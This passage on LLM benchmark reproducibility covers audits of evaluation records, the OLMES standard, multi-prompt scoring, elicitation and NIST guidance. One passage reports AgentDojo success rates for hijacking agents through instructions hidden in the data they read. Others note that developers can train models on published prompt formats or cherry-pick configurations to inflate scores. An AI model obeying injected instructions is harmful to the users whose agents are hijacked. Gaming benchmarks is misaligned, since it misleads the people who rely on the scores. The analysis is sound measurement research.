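For comparability, the rule is

(highest score − lowest score) / (metric's maximum − metric's minimum) > 0.05

The site flags gaps of more than 5 points between scores on a scale from 0 to 100. It would flag LLaMA-65B's two scores and list the recorded settings that differ.

### What the audit found

Reuel and colleagues applied these signals to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. A "result" in the first row below means one combination of model, benchmark path and metric.

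| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| How many results lack at least one field needed for the reproducibility signal? | 48,698 of 50,461 (96.5%) |
| How many pairs of a model and a benchmark have only one reporter? | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| When several organizations report the same metric, how often do their scores differ by more than the threshold? | 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) |
| How complete is the typical benchmark's documentation? | Median of 10.7% |

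The 96.5% figure comes from a short checklist. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% of results and the temperature from 93.9%. The checklist doesn't require a prompt, an extraction rule or a stop sequence, so even the other 3.5% of results may be impossible to repeat. But it is too strict for log-likelihood scoring, which needs neither a token limit nor a temperature.

The EvalEval Coalition has since asked developers for more information. *How to use Evaluation Cards* lists roughly the fields in the original check, and a later page on the site, *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, adds the reasoning budget, the harness version, the test set, the number of attempts and how the run handled long contexts. In their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues recorded more detail about scoring, including the extraction rule and how they treated unreadable replies.

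Developers documented their scores less thoroughly than outside evaluators documented theirs. The corpus had scores from both groups for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In these pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Part of this gap may arise because converters can copy settings from an outsider's harness logs, while a table in a developer's announcement has few settings to copy.

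The 98.2% figure describes only the results in this collection, and some models certainly have second scores that nobody has submitted. For 15.1% of the pairs on agent benchmarks, only the developer had reported a score, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks. Independent checks would be especially useful for agent benchmarks because their scores depend heavily on scaffolds and time limits.

Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure for disagreement, 7.2%, which is a share of all model-benchmark pairs reported by several organizations, or roughly 900 pairs. That total includes pairs whose scores can't be compared because the organizations used different metrics. The 51.9% covers only the 181 groups with comparable scores, so it is the better estimate of how often such scores disagree, though the sample is small and doesn't represent all published results.

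Some of the disagreements may not be real. The software that matches different names for the same model or benchmark was right for 98.3% of the models in a test sample but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. If it treats two benchmarks as one, a difference between their scores can look like a disagreement. It also groups dated versions of a model under one name. In one of the audit's examples, "Llama 3.2" has a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro from one organization and 61.8% from another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so these scores may belong to different models.

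The threshold is also fixed regardless of how many questions a benchmark has. On a 30-question mathematics exam, a rerun could easily change the score by two questions, or 6.7 points, which is enough to be flagged. A 4-point difference on MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions is far too large to be chance but isn't flagged.

The median completeness score of 10.7%, or three of 28 fields, mostly reflects how many benchmarks have a card. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card from Auto-BenchmarkCards, so the median benchmark had none. Benchmarks with a card can score much higher. MMLU-Pro, for example, has 26 fields filled in, and the other two are probably preregistration and maintenance status, which were empty for every benchmark. The low median is therefore weak evidence that creators documented their benchmarks badly.

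### Missing and mistaken entries

A voluntary format can't make developers publish their settings. The coalition treats a missing field as "a claim not made" and leaves it blank on its site rather than filling in a guess. It doesn't grade developers or rank them by completeness, so the main consequence of disclosing nothing is that careful readers trust the developer less.

Some information is missing because the evaluator never had it. *OracleProto* (2026), a benchmark of how well models forecast events, draws on 45 sets of runs and notes that its request records can't show whether a provider updated a model between runs. The records do show that GPT-5.4 ran at a temperature of 0.7 with its default reasoning setting and 1.0 with its high one, so comparing the two settings doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

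Entries can also contain errors that the validator can't detect. Organizations that submit results through their own Hugging Face accounts get a checkmark on the coalition's site. The EvalEval Coalition says it uses the mark to show that the numbers come straight from the source. Results can have a checkmark even if no one has repeated the run. Readers can report errors, but they are most likely to notice them in the results of well-known models.

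Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. The score measures documentation, and developers can fully document a badly designed test.

### What complete settings leave open

Readers who want to check an old result also need the model's outputs. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, examined 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the Inspect harness. For 14 of them, the surviving evidence was enough to recalculate a published claim without running any models.

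The task code and scoring rules were often available for the other 110 cases. In 47 cases, Qin and Tong couldn't link the evidence to the specific claim. Another 35 had no results for the models being compared, and nine lacked the judge's verdicts. The remaining cases had other gaps or came from a separate random sample. An evaluator could run many of these tests today, but new results wouldn't show whether the original claim followed from the original data. The census covers one version of one collection, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

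People who have the same outputs can still disagree about how to count them. AgentDojo measures how often an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. Qin and Tong applied different counting rules to the same stored AgentDojo outcomes. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded under two of these rules, so lower is better.

| Counting rule | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
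|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Conditional on utility (whether the agent does its ordinary task) | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |

Gemini is safer than GPT-4o-mini under the published rule and less safe under the other. Claude is the safest under both, and under the three other rules that Qin and Tong tried. They consider the utility rule disputed and exclude it from their main analysis, in which the order of the three models doesn't change. If a record states the counting rule, readers can see that this choice matters, but not which rule is right.

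Full disclosure also doesn't prevent an evaluator from choosing a favorable configuration. Choosing the best of Parupudi's 26 configurations for each model raised ten of the twelve models' scores by at most 1.5 points over the reference configuration. The weakest model gained the most, 6.1 points.

Choosing a configuration that hurts competitors had a much larger effect. Gemma4-31b, the leader under the reference configuration, lost 57 points under its worst one. Mixtral-8x7B rose from 11th place to first under another configuration, even though its score never exceeded 66.1%. Someone could publish a complete and truthful record of that comparison without disclosing that 25 others existed.

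### The cost of keeping records

Converters save users of the main harnesses most of the work of filling in fields, but recovering missing settings later is slow. Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their five-part audit to take about an hour per paper. They started it after spending an afternoon on two SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. They read both reports, which had used different scaffolds, and the repository, but still weren't sure which score to cite.

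Reusing shared results could save the cost of repeating runs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the datastore's roughly 230,000 results would cost between $4,140 and $368,000, assuming 1,000 questions per result, with 100 tokens in each prompt and 20 in each reply. The low estimate is for a cheap model without a judge, and the high estimate is for an expensive model at $1.60 per result, including the judge's tokens.

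The paper calls the low estimate unrealistic, and even the high estimate leaves out agents and long reasoning. But the total is a saving only if someone would otherwise have rerun every evaluation. Many of the results are also just scores taken from papers, so a researcher who needs the models' replies would still have to run the evaluation again.

### Whether shared records reduce disagreement

None of the studies cited so far tested whether adopting a shared schema makes evaluators' scores agree more often. Batzner and colleagues used their records to diagnose existing disagreements, and Reuel and colleagues measured how common gaps and disagreements were at one point in time. A direct test would track how often evaluators' scores agreed before and after they adopted the schema, and compare the change with that among similar evaluators who didn't adopt it.

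Such a test could measure success by the share of disagreements that a reader can explain from the records alone. This might be more suitable than the share of conflicting scores, which could rise after adoption only because better records make more scores comparable.

Recording settings also doesn't change the ones evaluators use. The gap between MMLU scores from lm-eval-harness and those from the benchmark's original code closed because volunteers rewrote the task after Hugging Face investigated the scores. Shared records could make such investigations faster, but evaluators would still have to agree on a configuration. Batzner told IBM Research that "once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift". That may prove right, but the audit came only a few months after the format's launch, too early to show such a shift.

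## Choosing a protocol: one fixed setup, many prompts, or tuning for each model

Evaluators who want to agree on how to run a benchmark must decide how much the setup may differ between models. They can give every model the same setup, test each model with many prompts and summarize the scores, or search for the settings with which each model performs best. The right choice depends on what they want to find out.

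### One fixed setup

Hugging Face's leaderboard once gave Llama-2-13B 59.4% on ARC-Challenge and Llama-3-8B 60.2%. Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6% for the same two models. The gap between the models was 0.8 points on the leaderboard and 11 points in Meta's results. Both tests could be called "25-shot ARC-Challenge", but the leaderboard used the cloze prompt and Meta used lettered options.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) use this case in *OLMES* to argue for a common standard. Their Open Language Model Evaluation Standard covers ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They developed it with 15 base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, which have had no further training to follow instructions. They give a reason for each choice in the standard, based on earlier studies or their own experiments, whereas the maintainers of lm-eval-harness mostly set their defaults by following model developers.

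| Choice | OLMES rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Question:" and "Answer:", with no instructions except MMLU's own line | The task is clear even to a model that follows instructions badly |
| Option labels | Capital letters, each with a space in front | Many tokenizers treat "A" and " A" as different tokens, and the model's answer will start with a space |
| Few-shot examples | Five, picked by hand from the training set, with a balanced mix of answers | More than five rarely changes scores much |
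| Questions | A fixed random 1,000 from most sets with more than 1,500 | Prompt formatting usually moves scores more than extra questions would |
| MMLU average | Macro | It better represents the range of subjects |

Three benchmarks have different opening words. For example, PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, uses "Goal:".

The reason for sampling questions is weaker than the others. Once everyone uses the same format, formatting no longer adds noise to a comparison, but the small sample still does. For a model that scores 80% on HellaSwag, the standard error is 1.3 points with 1,000 questions and 0.4 with all 10,042.

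For cloze prompts, an evaluator must also choose how to adjust for answer length. Gu and colleagues compared four methods: no adjustment, dividing the log-likelihood by tokens, dividing it by characters, and subtracting the log-likelihood the answer has when it follows only "Answer:". Subtraction gave the highest score for all 15 models on OpenBookQA, a science test, and for ten of them on ARC-Challenge, so OLMES uses it for both. Dividing by characters was best for all 15 on HellaSwag. On each benchmark, using the method OLMES prescribes instead of the best one for each model lowered scores by at most 1.1 points.

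Gu and colleagues don't always choose the method with the highest scores. On BoolQ, where the only answers are "yes" and "no", dividing each answer's log-likelihood by its number of characters slightly helps some models. But if a model gives both answers a log-likelihood of −0.70, dividing by the length with the leading space gives −0.175 for "yes" and −0.233 for "no", so "yes" wins only because it is a longer word. OLMES therefore makes no adjustment on BoolQ. EleutherAI argues against dividing by tokens because the result depends on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues reject this argument because the adjustment only ranks one model's answers against each other, and the tokenizer is the same for all of them.

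The most important rule is that the evaluator runs each benchmark in both answer formats, cloze and lettered, and reports the higher score. The table shows how this works on ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Lettered options | Cloze | OLMES score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 27.2% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.3% | 56.2% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.7% | 69.0% | 93.7% |

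As in Biderman and colleagues' tests, weak models did better with the cloze prompt and strong ones with letters. Eight of the 15 models scored close to chance with letters. Gu and colleagues also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through training. Its MMLU score with letters stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then rose above its cloze score. A developer who used only letters would have seen no progress early in training.

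OLMES therefore fixes a rule rather than a prompt, so it can compare one model's cloze score with another's lettered score. Llama-2-13B leads Llama-2-7B by 13.1 points under OLMES, by 14.7 when both answer by letter, and by 2.0 when both use the cloze prompt. The OLMES comparison is fair if the aim is to measure each model in whichever of the two formats suits it better, but the 13.1-point lead partly reflects the larger model's greater skill at answering by letter.

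To test whether small prompt changes mattered, Gu and colleagues altered the punctuation and the answer label, swapped three of the five examples, or did both, using five models on three benchmarks. The average over the original and the three variants was always within 1.4 points of the OLMES score, and they concluded that running four versions wasn't worth four times the computation. Single variants moved scores by up to 2.8 points. All the variants followed the same general principles, though, so the test is weak evidence about prompts that follow different ones.

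Gu and colleagues also left written answers, step-by-step reasoning and chat models to later work, so the published standard doesn't cover the way most people now test leading models.

### How a fixed setup can mislead

Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so a common prompt can handicap some models. Gu and colleagues reply that OLMES isn't meant to accommodate a model that can handle only, say, numbered options. They want to encourage developers to build models that respond sensibly to any reasonable input. That is fair to expect of a product, but it means a low score could reflect trouble with the format rather than a lack of scientific knowledge.

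Developers can also train models for a published format. OLMES specifies details as small as the two line breaks between examples, and a developer could add thousands of questions in that layout to a model's training data, which could raise its score without any gain in knowledge. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Sun and colleagues in which models did better on instructions from their training data than on new paraphrases. Habba and colleagues reported that Mistral did unusually well with MMLU's original instructions, which fits the same pattern. Neither finding shows that a developer tuned a model to a leaderboard on purpose, because popular prompts can also end up in training data by accident.

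Evaluators can look for this kind of tuning by changing the separators. Scores for the models Gu and colleagues tested changed by less than 3 points, so a much larger drop would be suspicious.

### Many prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that evaluators should run each model with many wordings of the same instruction. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, and annotators removed the faulty versions, leaving about 240 prompts per task for LMentry, a set of simple language exercises, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard. The team ran up to 16 open models on 100 questions with every prompt. A smaller experiment used human-written paraphrases for 14 more tasks.

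They measured how well the prompts agreed about the order of the models with Kendall's W. If m prompts each rank n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks, then

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

where R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if every prompt gives the same order. If two prompts rank three models in opposite orders, each model's ranks add up to 4, and W is 0. The values ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on LMentry and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least two prompts disagreed about more pairs of models than they agreed on.

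Some of this disagreement probably comes from the scoring, because strict answer extraction can make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% on a question about which of two words rhymes with a third, and 85% after a colon replaced a comma. Guessing would score about 50%, so at 8% the model probably gave replies that the scoring script couldn't accept.

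The difference in scoring may also explain why Gu and colleagues found so little variation. Their models saw five solved examples and could only choose among the listed answers. Most of the models in the other study had to write an answer in the right form and saw at most one example of that form.

Mizrahi and colleagues propose several ways to summarize the results. Let s(i) be a model's accuracy with prompt i, as a proportion between 0 and 1:

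- Best: the highest s(i)
- Average: the mean of s(i) over all prompts
- Saturation: 1 − (best − average), which is high if the best prompt is not much better than the rest
- Combined score: saturation × best

Here are two models with invented accuracies under five prompts.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 90% | 72% |
| Prompt 2 | 85% | 71% |
| Prompt 3 | 60% | 70% |
| Prompt 4 | 45% | 69% |
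| Prompt 5 | 40% | 68% |
| **Best** | 90% | 72% |
| **Average** | 64% | 70% |
| **Saturation** | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| **Combined score** | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Model A has the higher top score, but B has the higher average and varies less. Testing with only prompt 1 would put A 18 points ahead, while testing with only prompt 5 would put B 28 points ahead. The rank-flip rate is 2/5 because A wins under two of the five prompts.

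A company building one fixed prompt into its software can choose model A if it finds prompt 1 or 2. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average to developers announcing a new model, and the combined score to people choosing a model for a chatbot or another product with many uses. A model that scores 25% with every prompt has a perfect saturation of 1, so saturation alone does not measure quality.

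Real models can differ as much as these two. On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest score with their best prompts, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15% across prompts.

Luck also raises the best score. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of 240 prompts, and chance affects each prompt's score independently. With 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points, and the highest of the 240 scores will average about 64%. Using the same questions for every prompt reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the winning prompt on new questions.

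Running every prompt on every question is expensive. The main experiment took about 6.5 million replies, and the researchers estimated that repeating it with GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars. They used two shortcuts for OpenAI's models. They estimated the average score by picking a random prompt for each question and repeating this 20 times. They looked for the best prompt by trying all of them on ten questions, testing the top 100 on ten more, and running the top ten on the rest. With 175 prompts and 100 questions, a full run takes 17,500 replies, while the first shortcut takes 2,000 and the second takes 3,550.

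An evaluator who wants only the average score across all the prompts could ask each question once, with a randomly chosen prompt. This takes no more replies than an ordinary run and gives an unbiased estimate of that average. It can't show the best prompt's score or how much scores differ between prompts. For others to repeat the run, the evaluator has to publish which prompt went with each question.

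A harder problem is deciding which prompts belong on the list. A model's average score falls if the list includes many wordings it handles badly, even ones nobody would use in practice. Averages from two papers are comparable only if both used the same list, so multi-prompt evaluation also needs a standard. Developers can also train for a list of prompts, although this is harder than training for one.

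The models in this study date from 2023 or earlier, and Ku's results on law school questions suggest that rewording instructions now matters much less for strong reasoning models, at least on multiple-choice tests. Wording still seems to matter for agents. In Princeton University's tests of models released between early 2024 and late 2025, agents often coped with timeouts and garbled responses from their tools but could fail when a request was phrased differently. An evaluator could test a handful of prompts on a small sample to find out whether a larger experiment is worth paying for.

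### Tuning for each model

Solving a problem under any fair setup shows that a model can solve it, but a failure may be due to the model or the setup. Qwen3.6, for example, scored zero on RedSage-Bench only because of settings that left its replies empty. Anyone who claims that a model can't do something, such as help with a cyberattack, therefore has to show that they seriously tried to get it to succeed.

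This search for settings that bring out a model's abilities is called elicitation. NAAIMES describes it as a series of experiments in which evaluators rewrite unclear instructions, change the formatting to suit the model, or adjust how much it reasons, and see whether the results improve. They can do this by hand or have a language model suggest better prompts.

The evaluators mustn't tune the settings on the questions that produce the final score, or they will mistake luck for ability, as with the best of 240 prompts. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the benchmark into three sets with no questions in common:

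1. An exploratory set of about two to five questions, to see how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for comparing prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluators don't look at until they have finished tuning.

The split makes the final score less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so 20–30% of them is 40 to 59 questions. For a model that scores 77%, the standard error on a set that size would be 5.5 to 6.7 points, compared with 3.0 on the whole benchmark. NAAIMES presents the percentages as a rule of thumb, and on a large benchmark evaluators can tune on a much smaller share.

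Tuning makes comparisons harder because the score also depends on how much effort went into the search for good prompts. A developer might spend weeks on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's. The developer could report both scores honestly, but the gap between them would partly reflect the difference in effort.

How much unequal tuning matters depends on the benchmark. In Parupudi's multiple-choice tests, choosing the best configuration for each model raised most scores very little, so unequal tuning among those options could not have distorted a comparison much. Agents can gain far more, as Devstral-2's scores with two different scaffolds showed.

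Evaluators can limit the problem by fixing how they search for a prompt instead of fixing the prompt itself. Each model would get the same tuning questions, the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing the final prompt. OLMES does this on a very small scale by trying two answer formats and keeping the better one. Even this approach isn't perfectly neutral, because evaluators who know one model well will start with better prompts for it.

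### What official guidance asks for

NIST published AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, as a draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NAAIMES was still citing that draft in July. According to Princeton University's comment on it, the draft names four principles for designing an evaluation: comparability, external validity (how well the test matches real use), cost control and performance optimization, which is NIST's term for elicitation. Performance optimization can conflict with comparability because it favours a different setup for each model rather than a common one.

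Princeton researchers asked NIST to add reliability to its draft guidance as a fifth principle, with reliability measured through repeated runs and reworded instructions. This would bring something like the multi-prompt approach into the guidance. The draft already discusses sensitivity to prompts, but the researchers think the problem is more widespread than the draft suggests.

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes NAAIMES's document as the network's first best practice guidance. The document deals with the conflict by separating how models produce their answers from how evaluators grade them. Evaluators should use the same grading criteria and graders for every model, but they need to match prompts and settings only if they want to see how models respond to a particular prompt.

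This division is sensible, but the two halves overlap. Choosing log-likelihood scoring affects both, because the model then produces no answer to grade. A shared grading rule can also handicap a model, just as a shared prompt can. This seems to have happened to Gemma-4 with the search pattern on RedSage-Bench. Using the same grader is fair only if it can read every model's replies. NAAIMES does advise evaluators to check graders for bias and compare their verdicts with human ones on a sample.

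Because the choice of protocol is left to evaluators, the guidance relies heavily on documentation. NAAIMES asks them to record:

- the model version, the provider and any known details of how the provider runs the model
- the code commit, prompt templates, generation settings and scoring rules
- whether the model's safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
- how they divided the questions between tuning and the final test
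- each change they made while tuning, why they made it and how it affected the results
- the settings they tried and rejected, with the reasons for the final choice

Ordinary run records leave out the last item, though readers still have to trust that the list is complete. NAAIMES also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their plan before testing. This makes it harder to leave out an inconvenient run later.

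NAAIMES asks evaluators to keep full logs of the models' replies and the judges' verdicts, but it doesn't require them to publish the logs. According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft goes a little further. It suggests reporting results for individual questions as well as totals, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

All this takes time and money, and NAAIMES leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. Its document also excludes agents and refers readers to NIST's draft and other work on them.

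The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, though developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. NAAIMES notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A reproducibility requirement doesn't by itself favour any of the three protocols, because a second team can repeat any of them from a good enough record. For a tuned setup, the team can rerun the test with just the final prompt and settings, but would also need a record of the tuning to check that the evaluators tried equally hard with every model.
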